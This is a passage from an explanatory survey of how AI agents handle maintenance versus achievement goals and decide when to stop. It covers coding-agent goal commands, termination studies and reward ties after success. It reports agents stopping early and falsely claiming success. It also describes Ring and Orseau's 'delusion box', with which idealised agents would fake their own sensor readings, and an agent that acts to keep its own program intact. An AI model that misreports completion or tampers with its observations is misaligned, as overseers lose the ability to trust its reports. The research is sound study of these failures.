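Whether a reactive or proactive agent is better for the gate depends on how good the forecasts are. Suppose that over 100 days the river would push the gate open on ten days. A reactive agent makes ten repairs, and water gets into the town ten times. A proactive agent braces the gate whenever it predicts a surge, and bracing always works. If it predicts eight of the ten surges and raises false alarms on nine of the other 90 days, it braces the gate 17 times and makes two repairs. It acts 19 times instead of ten, but water gets into the town only twice. Most towns would accept that trade, though it would be less appealing if bracing the gate stopped all river traffic for a day.

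As with the heater, only proactive maintenance can satisfy G p here, and a single surge the agent fails to predict violates it.

In a team, prevention may need everyone's help. Kaminka and colleagues describe a convoy of robots that must stay close to a leader. In a reactive convoy, the robots correct the distance after it has grown too large. In a proactive one, the leader keeps announcing its position, and the others adjust their speed before the gap opens. They compared three kinds of team: those that shared the work of maintenance, those whose members maintained conditions individually, and those that used only achievement goals. The teams that shared maintenance performed significantly better in every domain tested, both in virtual environments and with robots. This supports treating maintenance as a separate kind of goal, but the improvement may come from the cooperation as much as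 from acting early.

### When a maintenance goal limits other actions

A maintenance goal can also work as a filter. Before acting, the agent predicts what each available action would lead to and rejects any that would violate the goal. The goal then restricts the actions the agent takes for other reasons, and need not trigger a plan of its own.

How far ahead an agent looks can determine whether it gets stranded. Suppose a rover leaves its base with 60% charge, uses ten percentage points per kilometre, and must never fall below 10%. Its goal is to examine a rock three kilometres away and come back. If it checks only the next kilometre at each step, it reaches the rock with 30%, turns round, and stops one kilometre short of the base with 10%, because going further would break the rule. If it checks all six kilometres before leaving, it finds that the trip would end at 0% and doesn't set out.

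A better condition can make up for a short lookahead. If the rover must always have enough charge to get home with 10% to spare, checking one kilometre ahead is enough to get it back. At two kilometres from base it has 40% and needs 30%. Another kilometre would leave it with 30% when it needed 40%, so it turns back. It has wasted four kilometres of driving, but it is not stranded.

In both versions the maintenance goal blocks every route to the rock. The agent can postpone the trip until its battery is fuller, give it up, or revise the achievement goal, for instance by choosing a rock two kilometres away, so that it gets home with 20% of its battery left. It could also relax the maintenance goal, but that goal offers little protection if the agent relaxes it whenever it is inconvenient.

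Sometimes the agent has to give up only some of what it planned. In their later work on measuring progress, Harland and colleagues note that several achievement goals may together violate a maintenance goal even though some subset of them would not. For example, a rover might have 70% charge and three experiments that use 20, 20 and 30 points. Running all three would drain its battery, but running any two would leave at least 20%, so the agent can choose which experiment to postpone.

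Sometimes no plan can satisfy both goals at the flood gate. If a barge needs to pass and every way of letting it through opens the gate, the barge waits until the operator changes one of the goals.

A filter that examines only the agent's actions also has a gap. The agent rejects running the motor in reverse because that would open the gate. But when a surge is coming, the gate will also open if the agent does nothing. The filter protects the gate from the river only if the agent treats inaction as an option and rejects it too, which leaves bracing the gate as the acceptable choice.

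### Programs that never drop the goal

Nils Nilsson proposed a simpler arrangement in the 1990s, called a teleo-reactive program. It is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent tests the conditions continuously and follows the first rule whose condition is true, for as long as that remains the case. A program for the gate needs three rules:

1. If the gate is closed, do nothing.
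2. If the motor has power, run the motor.
3. Otherwise, switch on the power.

The goal, a closed gate, is the condition of the first rule. Each action lower in the list should normally make the condition of a higher rule true. Switching on the power satisfies the condition of rule 2, and running the motor satisfies that of rule 1. If the water current closes the gate before the motor has power, the agent goes straight to rule 1 without running the motor. If a boatman later opens the gate, rule 1 no longer applies and the motor starts again.

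This lets the agent both take advantage of luck and recover from a lapse, two abilities that BDI designers built separately. It needs no repair goal and no record of what it has achieved. Without that record, however, the program cannot distinguish the first closing from the fifth. An operator who wants the gate closed only once has to latch the first condition or have another program switch this one off. The three rules are also purely reactive, although a programmer could add a rule at the top of the list for bracing the gate before a surge.

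### Forgetting, waiting and guarding

Suppose the gate closes on day 2, and a surge on the night before day 4 will push it open unless someone braces it first. On day 3 the agent has a correct forecast, and nobody else will touch the gate.

| Design | After the gate closes on day 2 | Day 3, surge forecast | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal, in GOAL or Winikoff and colleagues' design | Deletes the goal | Does nothing | Gate open, agent does nothing |
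| Reactive maintenance goal | Monitors the gate | Does nothing | Gate open, agent closes it |
| Teleo-reactive program with the three rules above | Keeps testing its rules | Does nothing | Gate open, agent closes it |
| Proactive maintenance goal | Monitors the gate and the river | Braces the gate | Gate closed |
| Lookahead filter that counts inaction | Checks each choice against the goal | Rejects doing nothing, braces the gate | Gate closed |

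The agent in the first row drops the goal once it is achieved, which frees the agent for other work and is right for a task like posting a letter. The reactive and teleo-reactive agents wait until something goes wrong, so they need a working sensor for as long as the goal lasts. The last two act before anything goes wrong, so they also need a model of the river that is good enough to act on. The first agent may have the same sensor and forecast, and may even record on day 4 that the gate is open, but it will not start the motor until somebody gives it the goal again.

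## How do today's language-model agents decide that they are done?

A BDI program stores its goal as data and tests the agent's beliefs to decide when to delete that goal. Most agents built today run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Such an agent's goal is usually a sentence in its instructions, such as "close the flood gate". That sentence stays there after the gate closes, so something other than deleting the goal has to end the work.

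Such an agent has two parts, the model and a runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model. They work in a loop:

1. The runtime sends the model its instructions and a record of everything so far.
2. The model replies with text, and the reply may include a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or start the gate's motor.
3. The runtime carries out any tool calls and adds the results to the record.
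4. A stopping rule determines whether the loop returns to step 1.

In the gate example, the model outputs a call to run the motor, the runtime runs it and returns the sensor reading, "closed", and the model writes that the gate is closed. Whether anything checks the gate again on day 4 depends only on step 4.

### Signals to stop

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys where 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build runtimes, get their signal to stop. Thirteen get it from something the model generates, and three from the runtime's own code. The documentation for the remaining one, CrewAI, gives a limit on the number of rounds but doesn't explain how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for variety, so these proportions don't describe the whole market.

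| Stop signal | What the runtime looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | A fixed phrase in the model's text that means the task is done | CAMEL |
| No tool call | A reply that contains text but no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| Completion call | A call to a tool that exists only to end the run | smolagents, Google ADK |
| Program state | An event or condition that the developer has defined in code | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
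| Hard budget | A limit on rounds, time or money | Semantic Kernel, five rounds by default |

The phrase, the missing tool call and the completion call are all ways for the model to claim that it has finished. A budget runs out whether or not the goal has been met, so frameworks mostly use it as a fallback. Vercel's AI SDK, for instance, ends a run when a reply contains no tool call, and otherwise after 20 steps.

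Ending a run when the model replies without a tool call is convenient, but the model may be explaining a plan or asking a question. In OpenHands, a coding agent, any reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. The code has a separate status for stuck runs.

Wang and colleagues compared stopping rules by running eight models through 12 simulated scenarios. With the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted. The task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower with a rule that relied on an explicit progress marker. Under that rule, 22.7% of runs ended because the model left the marker out, and only 1.6% ended on a false claim of completion. The models' instructions also differed between the two versions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

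With an outside check, the model that does the work does not decide when it is done. The check can be a script that runs a set of tests, or a second model that judges the first one's progress.

### The goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, the programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally stops when its model, Claude, judges that the work is done. Its /goal command adds an outside check. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command works as follows:

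1. The user types /goal and a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". The condition also serves as Claude's first instruction.
2. Claude works for one turn, which can include many tool calls, until it would normally return control to the user.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model.
4. The second model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason.
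5. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. After "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. After "impossible", it clears the goal and records it as failed.

The three verdicts resemble the "undecided", "true" and "false" of a runtime monitor. The two that clear the goal match Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a persistent goal. Unlike a monitor's "false", which is final, "impossible" is a model's judgement and may be mistaken.

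The second model judges only what appears in the conversation. It can't run commands or open files, so Claude has to run the tests and show the result. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how Claude should prove that the condition holds.

The loop can also end without a verdict. If Claude replies several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user with the goal still set. An error the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal, but an overloaded server does not.

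To limit the length of a run, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Taken literally, this makes the goal "the tests pass or 20 turns have gone by", which 20 unsuccessful turns would satisfy. A user who sees such a goal recorded as achieved still needs to check whether the tests passed.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a command with the same name. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex stores the goal with its conversation, along with a budget and a status: active, paused, complete or budget-limited. When a turn ends, Codex starts another only if the goal is active and within budget and no other work or user message is waiting. If one of these automatic turns contains no tool call, Codex doesn't start the next one, which prevents it from looping.

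Codex must compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files, before it marks the goal complete. In OpenAI's main example, the goal is to bring a web shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds while keeping the correctness tests passing. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't complete the goal, and neither does a drop to 110 if a correctness test fails. When the budget runs out, Codex summarises its progress and stops, but the goal does not count as complete. The model can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

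Codex and Claude Code differ in who judges whether the goal has been met. According to OpenAI, Codex uses the text of the goal as both the starting prompt and the completion criterion, and applies that criterion itself. It can rerun a test when a result is uncertain, but it is assessing its own work. In Claude Code, the judgement is made by a second model that did not do the work but has to rely on what Claude shows it.

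Both commands implement achievement goals (F p). Suppose a user asks for passing tests, the tests pass, and a colleague's change breaks them the next day. Claude Code has already cleared the goal, and it doesn't restore an achieved goal when the user reopens the session. Codex has marked the goal complete, so it starts no further turns. The goals that OpenAI calls persistent carry over from turn to turn only until the agent has met them once. A condition such as "without regressing correctness tests" stops applying when the goal it belongs to ends.

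Neither command suits a user who types "keep the tests passing". In Claude Code, the second model could return "met" the first time the tests pass, which would turn the request into an achievement goal. Or it could keep returning "not yet met" even though Claude had nothing left to fix. If Claude then stopped using tools, Claude Code would halt the loop after a few turns.

### Timed loops, routines and heartbeats

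Agents that start work on a schedule come closer to maintaining a goal. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a /loop command that repeats a prompt at a fixed interval, for example to check a proposed code change every five minutes and deal with new review comments. The loop ends when the user cancels it or the work is complete, for instance when the change is accepted. It runs on the user's computer, so it also stops if the computer is switched off.

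A routine runs on Anthropic's servers until somebody turns it off. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine checks a chat channel for bug reports every hour, and each run has the goal of dealing with every report it finds. The run ends when it meets that goal, and the next hour's run starts with a new goal of the same form. Sardina and Padgham's cleaning robot similarly adopts a new achievement goal each time the room gets dirty. If every run succeeds, the channel is repeatedly cleared of unhandled reports, which satisfies the restoration goal (GF p). This doesn't satisfy the maintenance goal (G p), because a report that arrives just after a run waits nearly an hour.

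OpenClaw, an agent that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has a similar feature called a heartbeat. According to its documentation, the runtime prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to follow a short checklist, if there is one. The user might write "anything urgent in the inbox?" on the list. The prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat old tasks from earlier conversations, so that a heartbeat doesn't restart finished work.

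If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed all-clear code. The runtime removes the code and, if the remaining text is no longer than 300 characters, discards that too, so the user sees nothing. If something needs attention, the model leaves out the code and writes an alert, which the runtime can forward to the user.

In Claude Code, a result of "met" ends the goal. In OpenClaw, the code for "all is well" ends only the current turn, and the next heartbeat arrives half an hour later whatever the model replied. The agent is then much like one with a maintenance goal in Harland and colleagues' Monitoring state, where the agent checks the goal's condition but runs no plan for it. The heartbeats continue until the user switches them off in the settings. The user can also restrict them to certain hours, and the runtime skips a heartbeat when the checklist is empty or other scheduled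 work is in progress.

Watching costs money even when nothing happens, because each heartbeat is a full turn of the model. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat that includes the whole conversation can use about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. One that starts with a fresh conversation uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens with the whole conversation and at most 240,000 with a fresh one. A longer interval also saves tokens but delays the detection of lapses. With a 30-minute interval, a lapse that occurs at a random moment goes undetected for 15 minutes on average.

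### Stopping too early

An agent can stop before it has finished the task or keep going after it has finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error premature termination and the second a termination miss.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case of premature termination. An agent running on qwen3.7-max had to carry out a multi-stage research project. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It had not run any experiments, and it scored zero.

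Other agents stop after substantial work. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent had to restore a customer's mobile connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but called the completion tool anyway, and the runtime stopped.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found the same error in long programming projects. Their benchmark has 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. In a typical step, the agent has two to four hours to upgrade an interpreter to the next version of a programming language. Hidden tests then grade the result.

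The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a project in only 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success. Some of these reports were probably nearly right, because in most projects a step fails if a single check does.

Zeng and colleagues found that the failing agents had checked their work only against their own expectations. An agent that misreads a requirement can write a test based on the same misreading, and the test will pass.

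### Continuing after the end

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied the opposite error in agents that fix bugs. They saved the agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every step and later ran each version through hidden tests. If the patch first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, the termination lag is S − F. The table gives the median lag for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

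| Model | First correct patch | Further steps | Share of the run after the first correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Step 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Step 38 | 57 | 60% |

The agents spent 48–63% of the further steps running tests and other checks, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They spent most of the rest reading files and searching the code. In 61–96% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent kept it to the end. In 1–8%, the agent later broke the patch and submitted a wrong one, and in the remaining runs it broke the patch and then repaired it.

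Only part of this lag is waste, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and so had no proof at step F that the patch was correct. The lag is an upper limit on what a perfect stopping rule could save.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after their own tests first pass, a signal the agents can see. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average after that point. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of a run in the mini-SWE-agent runtime and 66% in the SWE-agent runtime. In mini-SWE-agent, 80–87% of these runs ended with the patch the agent already had at that point.

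Yang and colleagues then tried stopping the agent once the tests had passed twice on the same patch. In a planned replication with 386 new runs, this rule cut costs by 23% and reduced the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the data were too noisy to rule out a larger one.

They also worked out when such a rule does harm. The change in the share of solved tasks is

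ΔQ = −r · u · δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have gone on to change its patch, and δ is the net benefit of those changes (the share that would have repaired the patch minus the share that would have broken it). Suppose the rule stops 80% of runs and δ is 0.1. If the agent would have changed its patch in 10% of the stopped runs, the rule costs 0.8 percentage points. If the figure is 40%, it costs 3.2.

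After a pass, the agent changed its patch in 40% of the stopped runs in the SWE-agent runtime but in only 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early lowered the score by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so δ was negative and stopping early helped.

Yang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to stop and asking it whether it was done, but neither worked. They had more success with fine-tuning, or further training, the agent's model on the agent's own runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them. The agent then stopped earlier by itself on new tasks, which reduced the cost by 30% and lowered the share of solved tasks by an estimated 1.2 percentage points.

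Continuing can also spoil the result of a task that should be done exactly once. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes an agent that added a sheet to an Excel file, did not signal completion, and kept adding more. Of the study's 2,148 partly completed attempts, 19.1% involved a termination failure, which includes stopping too early and repeating an action to no effect.

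Agents also persist with tasks they can no longer complete. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined what agents did in failed coding runs once an error had become unrecoverable. Only 18% of the agents stopped immediately, and the rest continued without making progress.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took programming tasks that an agent could solve and added a fault to the environment, such as making the source files read-only, so that the agent could not progress without help from someone with more access. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to establish that it needed outside help. On average, agents had enough evidence to recognise a fault after about 7.5 steps of an 80-step budget, yet 33.5% of the runs that needed help used up the whole budget.

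The agents could already end a run by submitting unverified work. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. This suggests that many agents could recognise the dead end but had no obviously acceptable way to stop. The tool made almost no difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. It also led to a few handoffs on tasks where trying again would have worked.

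### What models report about their own progress

Since most frameworks rely on the model's claim, Wang and colleagues tested whether models can report where they are in a task. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with problems such as a broken phone connection. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- information is still missing;
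- ready to act, but nothing has changed yet;
- something has changed, but the task is unfinished;
- completed.

To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state before looking at the model's answer. This method couldn't distinguish between the first two tags, so either one counted as correct before the first action.

Of the 11 models that ran on the full set of telecom tasks, four hardly ever gave a tag. Among the other seven, gpt-4.1 was correct in 5.8% of its reports mid-task and 88.9% after completion, and gpt-5.5 in 11.5% and 87.3%. In most of their mid-task errors, these two models reported a stage that was already over.

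OpenAI's newer gpt-6-astra had the opposite weakness. It was correct in 100.0% of 726 mid-task reports but in only 48.1% of 135 reports after completion, and every wrong report named an earlier stage. (These figures come from a lenient reading. The model wrapped its messages in a data format that the strict parser rejected, so a runtime with that parser would not have found a single valid report.)

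The errors after completion were concentrated in two situations. gpt-6-astra reported completion in none of the 18 opportunities where the task ended with a transfer to a human, and in none of the 42 cases on other tasks where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues think the model may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's issue was resolved. If so, the model was applying a stricter test for completion than the benchmark, and its caution was reasonable. Even so, a runtime that waited for the model's completion tag would have kept running after the benchmark counted the task as done.

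Wang and colleagues also built a controlled test, StageIF, from 12 scripted tasks. They wrote the conversation leading up to each report themselves, so they could choose exactly when a report was due. Six of the seven models in the main experiment reported much more reliably at the end of a task than before it. The most extreme was qwen3.5-35b-a3b, which reported correctly 97.9% of the time at the end and between 1.2% and 21.7% of the time at the earlier stages. In many of the failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call instead.

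At another point after the task had ended, when no report was due, most models still reported completion in 90–100% of cases. These extra reports are harmless if the runtime acts only on the first one, but if every report triggers an action, such as a message to the customer, the runtime will repeat that action.

A model's report of completion can also depend on more than the state of the task. In another experiment with nine models, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was as unfinished as before. The models may have been reporting that their own part was over. Because Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated, but the results show how a task can be closed when nobody has finished it. They conclude that a framework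 should not rely on a model's reports alone to control a task.

### When an outside check is worth its cost

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested whether Jev, a small, cheap decision model, could improve an agent's decisions about stopping. The agent used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to solve tasks in a terminal. Whenever the agent asked to finish, Jev either accepted the request or told it to verify its work first. At other points, such as after repeated errors, Jev could advise the agent to change its approach or abandon the run.

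On 21 tasks with three attempts each, the controller Jev raised the cost by 19% and left the success rate unchanged at 73.0%. A placebo that gave random advice at the same moments had about the same success rate and cost no more than running without a controller. The experiment also tested a set of fixed rules and a small language model as controllers. None of the controllers ever abandoned a run, although most of the failed runs without a controller ended at a time or spending limit. With only 21 tasks, the experiment might not have detected a moderate difference in success, but Jev raised the cost on 15 of them.

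The main reason was that the agent was already good at judging when it was done. Without a controller, 87% of its requests to finish were correct. When Vats replayed 53 of these requests to Jev, Jev sent 29 back for verification, but 23 of those came from runs that had succeeded. Jev's decisions were still somewhat informative, since 23 of the 24 requests it accepted were correct.

In the long projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, by contrast, failing agents often reported success, so an outside check would probably have more errors to find. Whether to add one depends on how often the agent's claims are wrong, how well the check detects the wrong ones, and how much harm a false report of success would do.

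### Evidence-carrying termination

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes an outside check, called evidence-carrying termination, that requires no judgement from a model. The agent can stop with the verdict "complete" only if it submits a certificate that an ordinary program can verify.

Suppose the task is to report the highest water level at the flood gate in March. The check uses three documents:

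- **The requirements**, which the operator fixes in advance. They list the answers the agent must supply, the places and dates the evidence must cover, and the calculations it may use.
- **The ledger**, which contains a receipt for every tool call, including what the call returned and whether it succeeded.
- **The certificate**, which the agent writes. For each answer it gives the value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that leads from the receipts to the value. Here it might give 4.2 metres, the 31 daily readings and "maximum".

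The verifier first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger. It then checks that every required answer is present, that each receipt exists and records a successful call, and that the receipts cover the right gate and dates. Finally, it repeats the calculation. If the readings come from April or their maximum is 4.6, the verifier returns "continue" with a reason code, and the agent goes back to work.

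Liu tested the method on 48 artificial tasks of six types, such as looking up a value or ranking a list. Each task had one correct version and eight versions with a fault, such as a missing answer, a reference to a receipt that doesn't exist, or a value altered after the agent retrieved it. The table shows the results for the 36 tasks that Liu reserved for the final test.

| Stopping rule | Approved, of 288 faulty versions | Refused, of 36 correct versions |
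|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's claim | 252 | 0 |
| Stopping critic from an existing agent program | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

For seven of the eight faults, the existing critic approved every faulty version. The language model caught most of the faults but rejected half of the correct versions. The last column matters because a rule that never let the agent stop would approve no faulty work.

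As Liu acknowledges, the perfect score partly reflects the test's design, since the faults violate the same conditions the verifier checks. A second experiment was more demanding because the agent could continue working after a refusal. Liu ran 24 new tasks and included 22 in the main analysis. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the existing program let the agent stop without support 40 times, while evidence-carrying termination never did. Across all 132 runs, including those that began with complete evidence, the agent finished with a supported answer 97 times under evidence-carrying termination and 92 times under the existing program. The check added about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run.

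The verifier can't catch mistakes in the requirements or the ledger. If the operator forgets to require something, a certificate without it will pass. If the water gauge is faulty, the receipts will record the wrong levels. Requirements are also hard to write for a task like "make this essay clearer", which has no answer that a program can recalculate.

A certificate suits an achievement goal because F p requires only that p hold at some point. A receipt showing that the gate was closed on day 2 remains valid after the gate reopens on day 4. For a maintenance goal, a certificate can cover only the period up to its latest receipt. The verifier could approve "the gate stayed closed throughout March" on 1 April, but if the requirements have no end date, it has to return "continue" every time.

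## What does an agent do when its goal gives it nothing more to gain?

Most of the systems described so far end the run or delete the goal once they accept that it is met. Suppose instead that the agent keeps running and choosing actions by the same rule. The gate closed on day 2, and on the morning of day 3 the agent is certain of this. (An agent with some doubt would still have a reason to check.) The achieved goal gives this agent no more reason to rest than to do anything else, although many people would expect it to rest.

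### Why every action is worth the same

The agent received one unit of reward when the gate first closed and will receive none after that. A policy's value from day 3 onward is the discounted sum of future rewards, so every policy is worth 0, whether the agent waits, wanders along the river bank or reopens the gate. Reopening the gate doesn't take back the reward for the first closing. An expected-utility maximiser faces the same tie if every history that satisfies F p has utility 1. Every continuation of the log now satisfies F p, so every policy has an expected utility of 1.

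Very small rewards and penalties can break the tie. The table gives the value of four policies from day 3 onward, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day and at most one action a day. The third column adds a penalty of 0.001 per action. The last column adds a reward of 0.01 for each day the agent counts passing boats, which is unrelated to its goal.

| Policy from day 3 | Goal reward only | With action cost | With action cost and boat reward |
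|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wander along the bank every day | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Reopen the gate once, then wait | 0 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Count boats every day | 0 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

With only the penalty, the agent waits, but the boat reward makes it count boats forever. The options differ only slightly in value, but a maximiser picks the one with the highest value, however small the difference.

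The same boat reward could not have distracted the agent before the gate closed, because putting off the closing for a day would have earned 0.01 and cut the value of the closing from 1 to 0.9. After the closing, the boat reward is the only reward left to gain, and it can even lead the agent to undo its work. If boats pass only when the gate is open, the agent does best to open the gate on day 3, even though the town floods, because it loses no reward for the flood and counting boats from day 4 is worth 0.08.

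An operator could make the agent wait by raising the penalty to 0.02 per action, which would outweigh the boat reward. But the penalty also applies to the actions needed to close the gate. Ignoring discounting, closing the gate is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 1,000 actions at a penalty of 0.001, or fewer than 50 at 0.02.

An agent with the maintenance goal (G p) has a reason to keep the gate closed while the goal holds, because reopening it would reduce the utility of the history from 1 to 0. After the first lapse, the goal has failed under every policy, so all policies tie and the agent has no reason to close the gate again. An agent with the restoration goal (GF p) can open the gate as often as it likes, provided that it always closes it again. A reward for every day the gate is closed avoids both problems, because the agent always gains by closing the gate today.

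### The goal-seeking agent

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and differ in what they maximise. One of them, the goal-seeking agent, receives a utility of 1 at the moment its observations meet the goal and 0 at every other moment. It can meet the goal only once, after which it has nothing more to gain. Because it discounts the future, it tries to meet the goal soon.

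Ring and Orseau then gave the agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. The gate agent could use one to make its sensor report "closed" while the gate stood open. They conclude that the goal-seeking agent would use the box, because its goal concerns only what it observes. The reinforcement-learning agent and an agent that tries to predict its inputs would use it too. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, behaves entirely as expected. It has no use for the box because it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen itself.

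In a second setup, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. Under reasonable assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can keep collecting reward as long as its program is intact.

The definition of the goal-seeking agent implies that it too has a reason to protect its program before it reaches its goal, because damage might keep it from succeeding. Afterwards its utility is 0 at every moment whatever happens, so it has no reason to protect its program or the gate. These arguments concern ideal agents and don't determine which action the goal-seeking agent takes once all actions have equal utility.

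### What breaks the tie

A program that compares actions has to return one even when they all score the same. Common numerical software returns the first of the tied actions, so the order in which the programmer listed them can determine what the agent does. If "open the gate" comes first, the agent opens the gate. If the program chooses at random each day among waiting, wandering and reopening the gate, it has a 98% chance of reopening the gate at least once within ten days (1 − (2/3)¹⁰).

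Designers can avoid this by choosing a default action themselves. For example, the first rule of the teleo-reactive program for the gate is to do nothing while the gate is closed. Other designers prefer the agent to be busy. Some runtimes send the model a standing prompt to explore and practise new skills whenever it has been idle for a few minutes.

Even "do nothing" needs a definition. A robot arm that has lifted a cube into position keeps it there by staying still with its fingers closed. If "do nothing" is defined as staying still with open fingers, the robot drops the cube.

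An agent's remaining goals also decide what it does when the satisfied goal gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose the gate agent has a second goal, to let a barge through. The two goals conflict while the agent is trying to close the gate. Once it has closed the gate and dropped that goal, it has no reason not to open the gate for the barge. Opening it satisfies the second goal, so the agent has achieved both goals as written, but the town may still flood.

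Agents that learn from experience rarely face an exact tie, because they work with estimates. If the true value of every action is 0, a trained network might estimate waiting at −0.002 and reopening the gate at 0.003, and the agent would reopen it. Such errors are most likely in situations that the training did not cover, which often include those after success, because training often stops there.

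### Training that ends at success

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns over many episodes, each of which runs from a starting situation to an end. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. If the episode ends with that step, the last term drops out and the agent moves its estimate towards r alone.

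Suppose every episode starts with the gate open and ends when it closes. The agent learns that closing the gate is worth 1. It never acts while the gate is closed, so it never corrects its estimates for that situation, which remain whatever the network happens to produce. A real river doesn't reset when the gate closes, so the agent has to act on those uncorrected estimates.

Longer episodes help only if the reward distinguishes between actions after success. If the agent gets no reward after first closing the gate, further training teaches it that every action from then on is worth 0, so the actions remain tied. A small penalty for each action teaches it to wait, while it learns to guard the gate if it gets a reward for every day the gate stays closed.

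Robots that learn by imitation have a similar gap in their training. Many now run on a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot completes the task. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The training data then contain no example of a robot that should hold still.

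Jang and colleagues tested six trained policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They used 200 starting positions and gave the robot an empty instruction. With all six policies, the robot moved in every episode. With five of them, it completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. They also gave two of the policies instructions for impossible actions, and the robot completed some task in 61.0% to 73.0% of those episodes.

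They then tried three remedies:

- They began the instruction with a warning to stay still unless there was a task. This stopped the robot with none of the six policies.
- They compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would plan for an empty instruction, and held the robot still if the two were nearly the same. This kept the robot still with five of the six policies when the instruction named no task.
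- They trained a policy further on data in which 15% of the instructions had been replaced by empty, neutral or random text, with holding still as the correct response. They did this three times from different random seeds. The robot then never completed a task without an instruction, but its arm stayed reliably in place with only one of the three resulting policies. The training also failed to keep the robot from starting when the instruction was impossible.

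No task was complete at the start of these episodes, so the experiment shows what the policies do without an instruction, not what they do after success. But the same examples are missing in both cases. If a policy's training data end when the task is complete, they include no examples of what to do with a bowl that is already on the plate.

Stopping can be an action that the agent has to learn, and demonstrations usually contain few examples of it. *StopWatch* (2026) studies robots that must find an object of a named kind and then issue a stop command beside it. Each demonstration contains a single stop, at the end. When the kind of object was not in the training data, a policy came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In many of the unsuccessful episodes, it walked past the object without stopping. The main problem was recognition, since the policy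 stopped much more reliably when the researchers gave it correct text before each action about whether the object was in view and how far away it was.

### Success once and success at the end

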